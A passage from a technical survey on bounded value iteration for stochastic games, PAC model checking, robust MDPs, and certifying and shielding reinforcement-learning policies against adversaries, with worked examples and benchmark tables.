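| 2 | {s2} | 0.45, from s2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

In round 2, if Maximizer escapes from s2, Minimizer's trapping reply sends the play to s0 or s1 with probability 1/2 each. The upper bounds of s0 and s1 now average 0.45, so the value of s2 is at most 0.45. Turn-based deflation uses L to discard Minimizer's bad actions and find the smaller components, whereas this procedure uses only U.

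Grobelna and colleagues prove that the upper bounds are valid in every round and that the loop stops for every ε > 0. In the convergence proof, however, they assume without argument that the hazardous and trapping strategies are the same for every earlier bound as for the limit. This step deserves a closer look because the 2018 proof for turn-based games did not account for choices that switch as the bounds approach the limit.

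Value iteration on concurrent games may also need a number of rounds doubly exponential in the number of states before it can stop. In the known worst case every state has value 1, so the upper bound is exact from the start and doesn't reduce the number of rounds L needs. The paper leaves an implementation to future work.

### Estimating the probabilities from samples

Suppose now that players take turns again, but the program can only simulate the game and count what happens. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, combine such counts with bounded value iteration and deflation. If action a was taken n times in state s and led to s′ in k of them, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent samples, gives a lower estimate of the transition probability:

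```
p(s, a, s′) = max( 0,  k/n − margin ),   margin = sqrt( ln(1/η) / (2n) )
```

The estimate is above the true probability with a chance of at most η. The estimates for one action add up to less than 1, and the missing probability could belong to any successor. The update for L therefore gives it the value 0 and the update for U gives it the value 1:

```
L(s, a) = Σ p(s, a, s′) · L(s′)
U(s, a) = Σ p(s, a, s′) · U(s′)  +  ( 1 − Σ p(s, a, s′) )
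```

Suppose an action leads to the target or a sink with probability 1/2 each, and five samples give one target and four sinks. With η = 0.1, the margin is 0.48, so the lower estimates are 0 for the target and 0.32 for the sink. If the sink's upper bound is already 0, the action gets the upper bound 0.68, which is still above the true value of 1/2 despite the misleading sample. With 500 samples split evenly, the margin is 0.048 and the interval is about 0.45 to 0.55. Making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples, here 50,000.

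### Recognising an end component

The search for end components needs only the graph of possible transitions, but that graph is uncertain when it is inferred from samples, and a missed exit can make deflation unsound. Suppose Maximizer's only action in a state returns to that state with probability 0.999 and otherwise reaches the target. The state's value is 1, but there is an 82% chance that 200 samples all return to it. The state then looks like an end component without exits, and deflation would set its upper bound to 0.

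No number of samples can rule out an exit that may be arbitrarily unlikely. Ashok and colleagues therefore assume a known number p_min that is no larger than any positive transition probability in the game. If an action has an exit, n samples miss it with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n. This is below η once

```
n ≥ ln(η) / ln(1 − p_min)
```

For p_min = 1/3 and η = 0.1, six samples are enough. For p_min = 0.01 and η = 10⁻⁶, the algorithm needs 1,375 samples of every action that seems to stay in a set before it deflates that set.

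Such a bound is often available. For example, one can read it from the source text of a PRISM model without building the states. If the number of successors of each action is also known, the program can sample each action until every successor has appeared, and it no longer needs p_min for this test.

### What "probably approximately correct" guarantees

A result is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − η over the random samples, the true value V(s0) lies in an interval of the stated width. If many people ran the whole procedure with η = 0.1, at most about one in ten would get an interval that misses V(s0), and they could not tell from the output that it was wrong.

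To keep the total error probability below η, the algorithm divides it among all the estimates. An action has at most 1/p_min successors, so each transition gets the share η · p_min divided by the number of actions seen so far. With six actions, p_min = 1/2 and η = 0.1, each share is about 0.008, and a margin of 0.05 takes about 960 samples, compared with 460 at an error probability of 0.1. The number of samples needed for a given margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of transitions.

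The algorithm alternates between simulating plays and running bounded value iteration from scratch on the new estimates. The first run may use half of the allowed error η, the second a quarter, and so on, so the total stays below η however many times the algorithm repeats.

A user can stop the algorithm at any time and get a valid interval, but the interval may be as wide as 0 to 1. Ashok and colleagues prove that some schedule of simulations reaches every precision with probability 1. That schedule has to cover the worst case, so it needs an infeasible number of simulations.

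The guarantee also assumes that the program can choose Minimizer's actions during sampling, or that Minimizer plays fairly. A real adversary could hold back its best actions until sampling is over.

In the experiments, each phase had 10,000 simulations and each run lasted 30 minutes on one core. The last column shows how many steps the earlier sampling algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues would need before its first update:

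| Model | States | Width, number of successors known | Width, only p_min known | Earlier algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 272 | 0.00945 | 0.171 | 10^338 |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.00007 | 0.0586 | 10^5,998 |
| cdmsn (game) | 1,240 | 0 | 0.8588 | 10^3,807 |
| cloud, N = 5 (game) | 8,842 | 0.00031 | 0.0487 | 10^71,484 |
| mdsm, player 1 (game) | 62,245 | 0.09625 | 1 | 10^182,517 |

The earlier algorithm could not have made a single update on any of these models, even if it had run for the age of the universe, about 10^26 nanoseconds. With the number of successors known, the new one reached an interval width below 0.01 on 15 of 16 benchmarks. With only p_min, it got below 0.1 on six and learned nothing on five. An interval estimated from samples never shrinks to a point, so a width of 0 can occur only where the graph alone determines the answer, and it is little evidence of how good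 the estimates are.

### Getting more from the same samples

Hoeffding's inequality applies to any bounded quantity, so it is looser than necessary for yes-or-no outcomes. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, recommend two older statistical methods, the Clopper–Pearson interval and a corrected version of the Wilson score interval. If an outcome never occurs in 100 samples, then with an error probability of 0.1, Hoeffding's two-sided interval runs from 0 to 0.122, while the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0 to 0.030.

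They also save samples by using the structure of an MDP:

- An action with two successors needs only one estimate, because the other probability follows from it.
- Actions that stay inside an end component need no estimate at all, because Maximizer can move freely inside it whatever the exact probabilities are.
- The same holds for actions that lead into a single end component with certainty.

Together, these changes reduced the number of samples by up to a factor of 100. The second saving depends on Maximizer controlling the whole component, so it doesn't carry over directly to games. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) extends PAC guarantees to the long-run average reward of an unknown MDP. These guarantees also require a lower bound on the transition probabilities.

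### Uncertain probabilities as a game against nature

The update for L above treats the missing probability as if an opponent controlled it. Robust MDPs make this idea explicit. Each action has a set of possible probability distributions, and the question is what a controller can guarantee if the worst one applies. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) introduces the subject through convex optimisation and game theory. The translation into a stochastic game has three steps:

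1. In state s, the controller, Maximizer, chooses an action a, which leads to a new state (s, a).
2. The state (s, a) belongs to Minimizer, here called nature, who chooses a distribution from the set for a.
3. Chance picks the next state from that distribution.

Nature may have infinitely many distributions to choose from, but only the corners of the set matter if it is a polytope, such as one defined by probability intervals. The average over the successors is linear in the distribution, so it reaches its minimum at a corner. Restricting Nature to the corners gives a finite game, to which bounded value iteration and deflation apply.

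Deflation is necessary even in very small games. Suppose the controller's only action reaches the target with a probability somewhere between 0 and 0.2 and otherwise changes nothing. Nature can always choose 0, so the value is 0, but without deflation the upper bound stays at 1. Raising the lower end of the range to 0.001 changes the value to 1, because play then reaches the target eventually. This sensitivity to small changes is another reason why sampling methods need p_min.

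The full game can be very large. If an action has 20 successors, each with a probability between 0 and 0.1, the set of allowed distributions has 184,756 corners, and nature gets an action for each. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) avoids building the game while keeping guaranteed bounds throughout the computation, and its prototype solved models with a million states in under a minute. For intervals, nature's best choice is easy to compute directly by sorting the successors by their current estimates and putting as much probability as allowed on the lowest ones.

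The translation assumes that nature's choice for one action doesn't restrict its choice for another, a condition called rectangularity. Suppose a robot must pass two stages, with success probabilities p and 1 − p, where p is the same unknown number between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst case is 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.24. In the game, nature can set the success probability to 0.4 in both stages, which gives 0.16, a valid but unnecessarily weak guarantee.

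*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) extends the correspondence with games to reward objectives and to models in which the controller observes only part of the state. Its translation preserves whole probability distributions as well as expected values. This matters for risk measures such as variance, which the expected reward alone doesn't determine.

### Other objectives

Reachability is unusual in that only the upper bound gets stuck. For the long-run average reward, both bounds can. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 4, and Maximizer owns a state with a loop that gives a reward of 2 per step and an exit to a region that gives 1 per step. Staying in the loop is best, so the state's value is 2. But the Bellman update takes the maximum of the state's own estimate and 1, so L rises from 0 to 1 and stops, while U stays at 4.

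The 2023 framework by Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger handles such cases with the staying values from the section on correctness. It deflates U and also raises L by the symmetric operation, called inflation. The staying values may need approximation, so the algorithm keeps bounds on them too. The framework gave the first stopping criteria for stochastic games with total reward and long-run average reward.

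Parity objectives are harder still. Each state has a number, and Maximizer wins if the highest number that occurs infinitely often during play is even. Such objectives can express, for example, that a system must answer every request, however many there are. Suppose state x has the number 2, state y has the number 1, and the only move from each state leads back to itself. Maximizer wins from x and loses from y, so the values are 1 and 0. The Bellman equations reduce to V(x) = V(x) and V(y) = V(y). Their least solution is 0 for both states and their greatest is 1 for both, so neither gives the correct values. Value iteration from below stays at 0 in x, and value iteration from above stays at 1 in y. Phalakarn and Hasuo published the first bounded value iteration for stochastic parity games in July 2026.

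## What does a bound prove about a fixed policy that faces an adversary?

A policy trained by reinforcement learning often stays fixed once it is in use. To measure its risk against an adversary, we can make the unsafe states the target. The adversary tries to reach them, so it is Maximizer, and the system the policy controls is Minimizer. The policy's risk is the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state that any adversary can achieve against it.

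### Which bound proves which claim

Suppose the risk must be at most 0.5. An upper bound of 0.48 proves that the policy meets this requirement. A lower bound of 0.48 doesn't, because the risk could still be anything from 0.48 to 1. A lower bound of 0.52 proves that the policy fails. The lower bound L can therefore refute a safety claim but can't establish one, however many rounds of value iteration are run. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) make this point in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* about ordinary value iteration, which gives only a lower bound on the risk.

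If the target is a goal, such as the courier's depot, the policy plays Maximizer and the roles of the bounds swap. A lower bound L ≥ 0.7 proves that the robot arrives with probability at least 0.7 against every adversary, and an upper bound U < 0.7 refutes this guarantee.

| Claim | Who chooses in the model | Proved by | Refuted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| This policy's risk is at most x | the adversary | U ≤ x | L > x |
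| This policy reaches the goal with probability at least x | the adversary | L ≥ x | U < x |
| Some policy has a risk of at most x | the system and the adversary | U ≤ x | L > x |
| Every policy that uses only certain actions has a risk of at most x | the adversary, for both sides | U ≤ x | L > x |

A bound on the risk of reaching an unsafe state doesn't prove that the system reaches its goal. Play may go on forever without reaching either, so a risk of at most 0.3 doesn't imply success with probability at least 0.7.

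Testing a policy against opponents also gives only lower bounds on its risk. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied a game between two simulated humanoid robots, in which a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary trained blocker beat the runner in 47% of games. The researchers trained a new blocker against the same fixed runner, using less than 3% of the runner's own training time, and it won 86% of games. It never stood up, but lay in positions that disrupted the runner's policy. The 47% loss rate therefore greatly underestimated the runner's risk, and 86% may be an underestimate too. Further training protected the runner against this blocker, but repeating the attack produced another blocker that beat the runner.

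### Fixing the policy leaves one player

A memoryless policy π takes action a in state s with probability π(s, a). Once π is fixed, the system has no choices left. Each state has a single distribution over next states, the average of its actions' distributions weighted by π, as in the induced Markov chain from the first section. Gross and Spieker (2024) combine a policy with its environment this way in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. In their example, the policy chooses "up" in state A with probability 0.3, and "up" leads from A to B with probability 0.2, so this action contributes 0.06 to the probability of moving from A to B. The method uses only the neural network's action probabilities in each state, so the size of the network doesn't matter.

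Fixing one player's policy turns the game into an MDP in which only the adversary chooses, because the adversary's states keep all their actions. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020) calls this the induced MDP.

The reduction also works when both sides move at once. If b is the adversary's action, the combined model has the transitions

```
P(s, b, s′) = Σ π(s, a) · δ(s, a, b, s′),  summed over the actions a
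```

Fixing the policy leaves an MDP with only one player, which removes the difficulties of concurrent games, where optimal strategies may not exist. Gleave and colleagues train their adversaries in this MDP. Their attacker can only sample the victim's actions, so it doesn't know the transition probabilities and has to learn by playing. A verifier who has both the policy and a model of the game can compute those probabilities.

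The same approach works when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that evaluating a fixed policy in a robust model amounts to solving an MDP in which only nature chooses, if the uncertainty is rectangular in the sense of the previous section. For an upper bound on the risk, nature and the adversary both maximize the risk, so they can be treated as a single Maximizer.

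Every end component of the combined MDP belongs to Maximizer, so collapsing is enough and deflation for games is unnecessary.

When the target is a goal, the adversary is Minimizer, and the solution is even simpler. A graph search finds the states from which the adversary can avoid the goal with certainty, and the algorithm fixes their value at 0. The Bellman equations then have only one solution, so both bounds converge without collapsing any end components.

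*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* uses this to certify lower bounds. Because x ≤ B(x) doesn't by itself prove that x is a lower bound, as shown earlier, the certificate also gives each state a rank. Targets have rank 0. Any other state with x > 0 must have a finite rank, and every action available to the adversary there must have some chance of leading to a state of lower rank. This prevents the adversary from keeping play away from the targets forever.

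For the policy that always sends the courier into the corridor, the ranks are 0 for the depot, 1 for the gate and 2 for the start. An estimate of 0.8 for both the gate and the start passes the Bellman test, since blocking gives 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.8 and opening gives 0.9. This proves that the courier arrives with probability at least 0.8.

### Three policies for the three-state game

The three-state game from the section on deflation can model a security problem. State p is a load balancer, which sends each incoming connection to server q or server r. An attacker who reaches a server can attack it once or reconnect, which leads back to p. An attack succeeds with probability 0.3 on q and 0.6 on r. A successful attack leads to the unsafe state, and a failed one locks the attacker out permanently.

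| Policy of the load balancer | Simple upper bound at p | End component containing p | Risk, found by collapsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| always q | 1 | {p, q} | 0.3 |
| always r | 1 | {p, r} | 0.6 |
| q or r at random, 1/2 each | 1 | {p, q, r} | 0.6 |

The simple upper bound is correct, but it stays at 1 for all three policies because the attacker can always reconnect, so we can't use it to tell a good policy from a bad one. Once we collapse the end components, a single update gives the exact risk, which is the value of the attacker's best exit.

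Choosing between q and r at random is as dangerous as always choosing r, because the attacker can disconnect whenever the connection goes to q and attack only on r. The probability of never landing on r in n connections is 1/2ⁿ, so the attacker almost surely reaches r eventually and then succeeds with probability 0.6. An attacker who attacks immediately succeeds with probability 0.45, the average of 0.3 and 0.6.

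The lower bound at p for the random policy is 0, 0.45, 0.45, 0.525, 0.525 and 0.5625 after rounds 1 to 6. If the requirement is a risk of at most 0.5, the policy looks acceptable after round 3, when the bound is below 0.5 and has not changed since round 2. After round 4 the bound is 0.525, so the policy violates the requirement.

The same argument applies if the balancer chooses r with any probability c > 0. The risk is 0.3 for c = 0 and 0.6 for c = 0.000001, although in the second case the attacker needs a million connections on average to reach r. This matters for learned policies because many neural networks compute action probabilities with softmax, which gives every action a positive probability. A network that has learned to prefer q would still sometimes choose r.

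Limiting the number of connections removes the jump. With at most N connections, the adversary's best plan is to wait for r and attack q only on the last connection, so the risk is 0.6 − 0.3 · (1 − c)ᴺ. For c = 0.01, this is 0.329 with 10 connections, 0.490 with 100 and almost 0.6 with 1,000.

### When the system's choices stay open

To find the safest policy, we leave the choice at p to the system, which makes the model a two-player game again. Deflating the whole component gives a bound of 0.6, which doesn't prove that any policy is better than "always r". Deflating {p, q} gives a bound of 0.3, which proves that a policy with this risk exists. Choosing the action with the lowest upper bound then gives "always q".

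We may not find this policy if we evaluate one policy and then look for better actions. Under "always r", all three states have a risk of 0.6, including q, because an attacker on q can reconnect and get sent to r. Switching to q therefore seems not to reduce the risk, although it would halve it.

The value of the game can also differ from the risk of a particular policy. If an engineer computes a value of 0.3 but deploys the random policy, the system's risk is 0.6. To certify the deployed policy, the engineer has to fix that policy in the game and compute an upper bound for the resulting MDP.

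A safety filter also has to be based on the game, because it blocks a policy's action when the lowest risk the system can guarantee afterwards, whatever the adversary does, is too high. If the highest acceptable risk is 0.4, a filter based on the deflated bounds allows q and blocks r, while one based on the simple upper bound blocks both. A filter based on L could allow actions that are too dangerous. In the version of the game with the waiting state, L(r) is below 0.4 for the first five rounds, so a filter built from L during those rounds would allow r.

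Even with exact values, such a filter doesn't guarantee that the total risk stays below the threshold. Suppose a machine can stop safely or continue, and each time it continues, it has an accident with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the same state. The lowest possible risk after choosing to continue is 0.1, since the machine can stop afterwards. A filter with threshold 0.1 therefore always allows the machine to continue, and a policy that never stops will eventually have an accident with probability 1. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a filter of this kind over a limited number of steps and notes that play may still reach states where the guarantee no longer holds.

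We can check the filter itself by letting the adversary choose among the actions the filter allows. This gives an MDP whose value bounds the risk of every policy behind the filter. For the machine, this value is 1, so the filter alone does not guarantee a risk below 1.

The same idea helps when a policy is known only through an abstraction, for example when an analysis of a neural network shows which actions it may take in a region but not exactly when it takes each one. Suppose we know only that the load balancer chooses between q and r. If the adversary makes this choice, the risk is 0.6, which is an upper bound for any such policy. If Minimizer makes it, the risk is 0.3, which is a lower bound. We can compute the upper bound by solving an MDP, since the adversary makes every choice, but the lower bound requires solving a game because the two players have opposing goals.

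Abstracting the environment can also lead to a game against nature like those in the previous section. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), for example, divides a continuous state space into finitely many regions and estimates an interval for each transition probability from sampled data.

### Policies with memory

The reduction above assumes that the policy looks only at the current state. If it also has a memory, the memory must become part of the state. *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (2021) describes a finite-memory policy by a set of modes, the probability π(m, s, a) of taking action a in state s and mode m, and the probability u(m, s, m′) of switching to mode m′ after visiting s. The combined model has a state (s, m) for each pair:

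```
system's states:     P( (s, m), (s′, m′) )    = u(m, s, m′) · Σ π(m, s, a) · δ(s, a, s′),  summed over a
adversary's states:  P( (s, m), b, (s′, m′) ) = u(m, s, m′) · δ(s, b, s′)
```

Memory can reduce the risk. Suppose the load balancer chooses a server at random on a client's first connection and always sends that client to the same server afterwards. The attacker then stays on q or r, each with probability 1/2, and the risk is 0.5 · 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.45. The policy has three modes, "not yet assigned", "assigned to q" and "assigned to r", so the combined model has nine states instead of three, not counting the target and the sink. Seven of the nine are reachable.

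The adversary in the combined model can see the policy's mode. If a real adversary can't, the upper bound is still valid but may be higher than necessary.

With k modes, the model becomes up to k times as large. A policy that decides from the last five states of a 20-state game needs up to 20⁵ = 3.2 million combined states. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that recurrent neural networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next, are also state machines. But a hidden state of 64 numbers with 32 bits each has up to 2^2048 possible values, far too many to list.

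Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, extract a small finite-state controller from the recurrent neural network and combine it with the model. The result holds for the extracted controller, so it applies to a system only if the system runs that controller or a network that behaves the same way.

Finding the best policy is notoriously hard when a system observes only part of its state, but checking a fixed policy is easier. A fixed policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state and mode, because the state determines what the policy observes.

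### What the certificate assumes

The upper bound holds against every adversary strategy in the model, including adversaries that know the policy, learn, or randomize. It depends on three assumptions about the system outside the model.

The model must be correct, because even tiny errors can matter if play can last as long as the adversary likes. Suppose the balancer follows "always q", but server q is unavailable for one connection in a million and the balancer then falls back to r. A model without this rare event gives a risk of 0.3, but the true risk is 0.6, because the attacker can keep reconnecting until it happens. With a limit of 1,000 connections, the rare event raises the risk only to 0.3003. A certificate check can't detect such an error, because it tests the bound against the same model. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* lists programming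 bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding and faulty external libraries as sources of wrong results, and an independent check can catch the wrong results they cause.

The bound holds only if the adversary is limited to the actions in the model. If the attacker can pretend to be a new client, the balancer's memory no longer helps and the risk rises from 0.45 to 0.6. Gleave and colleagues assume an adversary that can influence what the victim sees only by moving its own body, as a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but can't change the pixels in its camera image. A certificate for that adversary doesn't cover one who tampers with the camera. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (2021) considers adversaries who change the transition probabilities and notes that the definition could be extended to changes in the policy itself. The model can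 include such attacks as extra actions, but this makes it larger.

Fixing the adversary's policy makes the model smaller, but the result then holds only against that policy. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) fixes the policies of all players, which leaves a Markov chain. In the final phase of a Pokémon battle, the second player wins with probability 0.66 against the fixed opponent. In another endgame, the model with all choices open had 31.5 million states and didn't fit into memory, while fixing both policies reduced it to 6,720 states.

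Finally, the policy checked must be the one in use. Gross's method replaces a randomised policy with one that always takes the most likely action. If the load balancer chooses q with probability 0.99 and r with probability 0.01, this check gives 0.3 although the true risk is 0.6. Gross and Spieker measured the effect on a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, in which the player climbs a wall and must avoid falling objects. The probability of ever colliding was 0 when the player always took the most likely action, but 1 when the player drew actions at random, as the trained policy prescribes. In their three other comparisons, the two methods gave the same results to the precision reported.

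Rounding very small action probabilities to 0 can have the same effect as ignoring them. Further training also invalidates the certificate because it changes the policy. However, Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems usually freeze a model after validating it.

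## How have learned policies been checked or shielded this way?

Fixing a learned policy leaves an MDP in which only the adversary chooses, so in principle collapsing end components is enough to check the policy. But neural networks often act on continuous measurements such as speeds and angles, which gives the model infinitely many states. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), the usual procedure after training is to give a solver the policy and a safety property, and the solver returns a counterexample, a guarantee or a map of unsafe regions. Other researchers leave the policy unchecked and add a shield, a safety filter of the kind described in the previous section.

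### Grouping states into regions

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied neural-network controllers for two standard balancing tasks, a cartpole and a pendulum. The controller's actions sometimes fail, for example by having no effect or by happening twice. From one exact starting position, the risk over k steps is a finite calculation. But a controller can start from infinitely many positions, so they group the states into boxes and bound the risk of each box:

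1. Start with boxes that cover all initial states.
2. Split each box into parts in which the policy takes the same action throughout. This requires an analysis of the network itself, because testing a few points can't show that the points between them get the same action.
3. For each part and each possible fault, compute a box that contains every state the system could reach next.
4. Count a box as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state.
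5. After k steps, compute the highest probability of reaching an unsafe box.

The abstraction adds a choice in step 2. The model records only which box the system is in, so Maximizer chooses the part of the box. If one part has a risk of 0.02 and the other 0.1, the box gets 0.1, which is a valid upper bound for every state in it. Maximizer represents the missing information and need not be a real opponent.

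A randomised policy can give an action different probabilities at different points of a region, which adds a second kind of choice. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore computes an interval for each action's probability. The network scores each action and converts the scores into probabilities. An action is most likely when its own score is highest and the other scores are lowest. Mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method, finds these extremes over the whole region. The result is a robust MDP like those in the section on unknown probabilities.

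Suppose a car must brake in every step to avoid a crash, and in some region the policy brakes with a probability between 0.90 and 0.98. The risk of a crash is then at most 0.1 per step. If the car stays in the region for seven steps, the bound grows to 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52, although the true risk could be as low as 1 − 0.98⁷ = 0.13. Wide intervals therefore give bounds that are correct but too loose to be useful. This can be fixed by splitting regions until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen amount within a region.

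Maximizer chooses both the part and the probabilities to raise the risk, so the problem has only one player. If the system's own actions are also left open, it becomes a two-player game, because a second player chooses those actions to lower the risk.

Bacci and Parker solve the abstract model with robust value iteration in an extension of PRISM. They limit the time to a fixed number of steps k, so value iteration can stop after k rounds and gives the k-step probability exactly, apart from rounding. End components don't matter because play can't stay in one forever within k steps. The abstraction overestimates the risk, so the result is a guaranteed upper bound, but only for the first k steps.

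One of their benchmarks is a cruise controller that must not hit the car ahead within seven steps. Its network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They tried regions of several shapes on a four-core PC. "Reuse" means that a region lying inside an earlier one is replaced by the earlier one:

| Shape of regions | Allowed spread | Reuse | Abstract states | Upper bound on risk | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
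| Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | yes | 3,063 | 0.12 | 30 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | yes | 6,394 | 0.078 | 60 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | no | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |

All five bounds hold at once, so the risk is at most 0.031. The bound in the first row is at least twenty times the actual risk, so a user who saw only that row might have rejected the controller. For a bouncing ball that a paddle must keep in motion, using octagons gave an upper bound of 0 on the risk over 20 steps in 33 minutes, while using rectangles gave 0.63 in 30 minutes. For a pendulum, the bound was 0.057 over six steps. These horizons were typically the longest the method could handle in three hours, and most of that time went into building the model rather than solving it.

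### Blocking risky actions

A shield computes the risks before training and then restricts the learner. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) used probabilistic model checking for this purpose. Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021), in *TEMPEST*, extended the idea to stochastic games with a tool built on Storm. The shielded system is Minimizer and everything hostile around it is Maximizer. If V(s) is the lowest risk that the system can guarantee from s, a shield with threshold θ works as follows:

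```
risk(s, a)  =  Σ δ(s, a, s′) · V(s′),  summed over the successors s′
allowed(s)  =  all actions a with risk(s, a) ≤ θ,
               or the actions with the lowest risk if there are none
```

A shield can give the learner the list of allowed actions before it chooses, which requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list. Alternatively, the shield can let the learner choose freely and replace any forbidden action. This works with any algorithm but can bias learning, because the system then performs an action the learner didn't choose.

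The 2021 version of TEMPEST uses ordinary value iteration. In its warehouse example, a robot must avoid colliding with other robots during the next 14 steps, and the games have 5,184 to 186,624 states. As with the cruise controller, the limit on the number of steps makes value iteration exact, but it also means the shield doesn't account for later collisions. If a one-way corridor leads to a certain collision after 20 steps, the risk within 14 steps is 0 at the entrance, so the shield lets the robot in.

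Removing the limit removes the blind spot, but then it matters whether the computed risk is too low or too high. If the target of the state with the 0.98 loop from the first section is an accident, ordinary value iteration with a threshold of 0.01 stops at a risk of 0.0198. A shield with θ = 0.05 would therefore allow an action that leads to this state, although the true risk is 0.5. Learning makes such an error worse, because a learner that finds a reward after a wrongly allowed action will take that action repeatedly. If the shield uses the upper bound U instead, an error can only make it block actions it could have allowed.

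In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) replaced the game solver in TEMPEST because the tool had no sound algorithm for games. The new solver follows the deflation article by Eisentraut and colleagues. An accompanying Python library connects the shields to common learning software.

They tested it on two small grid worlds, averaging five training runs each. The first has no adversary, so it is an MDP. The agent crosses slippery ground next to lava and slips with probability 0.1. Agents with shields at θ = 0.01 and θ = 0.001 rarely fell into the lava, while an unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In the second, an opponent follows a fixed patrol route, but they modeled the opponent as an adversary when building the shield. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and evade the opponent, while the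 unshielded one never learned to evade it.

Because of this assumption, the model of the second world is a two-player game. Both players can keep moving around the grid, so the game very likely contains shared end components, the case deflation handles. But the threshold in this experiment was 0, so the shield only needed the states from which the agent can avoid capture with certainty. A graph search can find these without numerical bounds, so the experiment is a weak test of the new solver.

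### Limiting the total risk

Pranger and Könighofer write that their shield provably enforces the threshold, which is true for θ = 0. For higher thresholds the risks can add up, as in the previous section's example of the machine that never stops. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with only three decisions. The last step always carries a risk of 0.1, and in each of the two steps before it the agent may take a gamble that fails with probability 0.1. Taking one gamble raises the lowest achievable risk from 0.1 to 0.19. A shield that accepts this increase in one step also accepts it in the next, so an agent that takes both gambles has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

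Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve the problem by giving the agent a risk budget. The state becomes a pair (s, q), where q is the risk that the agent may still take. With each action, the agent also announces a budget q′(s′) for every possible successor, under two conditions:

```
Σ δ(s, a, s′) · q′(s′) ≤ q          the average new budget is at most the old one
q′(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′         no budget is below what the system can achieve
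```

β is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk and equals 1 in unsafe states. The expected budget never rises, and an accident uses up a budget of 1, so the total risk can't exceed the initial budget.

Suppose the machine has an accident with probability 0.1 each time it continues, and it starts with a risk budget of 0.19. If it continues, its new budget q′ must satisfy 0.1 + 0.9q′ ≤ 0.19, so q′ is at most 0.1. If it continues again, its budget falls to 0 and it must stop. The probability of an accident over the two attempts is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which equals the starting budget.

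This shield needs β to be an upper bound that no Bellman update raises, the property that made U a certificate. Otherwise, the agent can get stuck. Suppose β were the lower bound 0.0198 in the state with the 0.98 loop, and the agent entered it with this budget. The next budgets would have to average at least 0.01 + 0.98 · 0.0198 = 0.0294, which exceeds 0.0198, so the shield would allow no action. With the correct value of 0.5, the required average is 0.01 + 0.98 · 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent can continue.

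The paper computes β by interval iteration, so the bounds are guaranteed. It describes the end components in its models as trivial, so they need no elaborate treatment. The six environments have from 81 to somewhat more than 100,000 states, with risk limits from 0.001 to 0.05. The largest is a version of Pac-Man with one ghost. Agents trained with the shield met the risk limit during and after training in all environments, and collected more reward than two standard methods that learn the constraint during training. They learned more slowly than unshielded agents, especially where the direct route was too risky and they had to find a detour.

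### Can a shield allow every safe policy?

Heck and colleagues prove that a shield can't both guarantee a risk limit strictly between 0 and 1 and leave unchanged every policy that already meets it. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and a fair coin toss leads to state s1 or s2, where the agent can choose a safe action or one that certainly causes an accident. If the agent reaches s1 and chooses the bad action, a shield that blocks it interferes with a policy that chooses the safe action in s2 and so has a total risk of only 0.5. A shield that allows it must block the bad action in s2, which interferes with a policy that chooses the bad action only there. The shield observes only one branch, so it has no information about what the agent would have done in the other.

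This result doesn't apply to the budget method because the agent must provide more information. Before the toss, the agent must announce a budget of 1 for one state and 0 for the other, or something in between. Both safe policies can do this, but the policy that misbehaves in both states can't.

For agents that don't announce budgets, Heck and colleagues build shields step by step. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then add a decision observed in earlier runs if even the worst policy allowed by the larger shield would still meet the limit. The shield can also grow during use, but only between episodes, because updating it during an episode can make it unsafe.

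They compare these shields with one that checks each action separately and with the classical kind, which allows only the safest actions. The following results are for agents trained purely for reward, with a risk limit of 0.2. The percentages are the shares of the agent's actions that the shield allowed:

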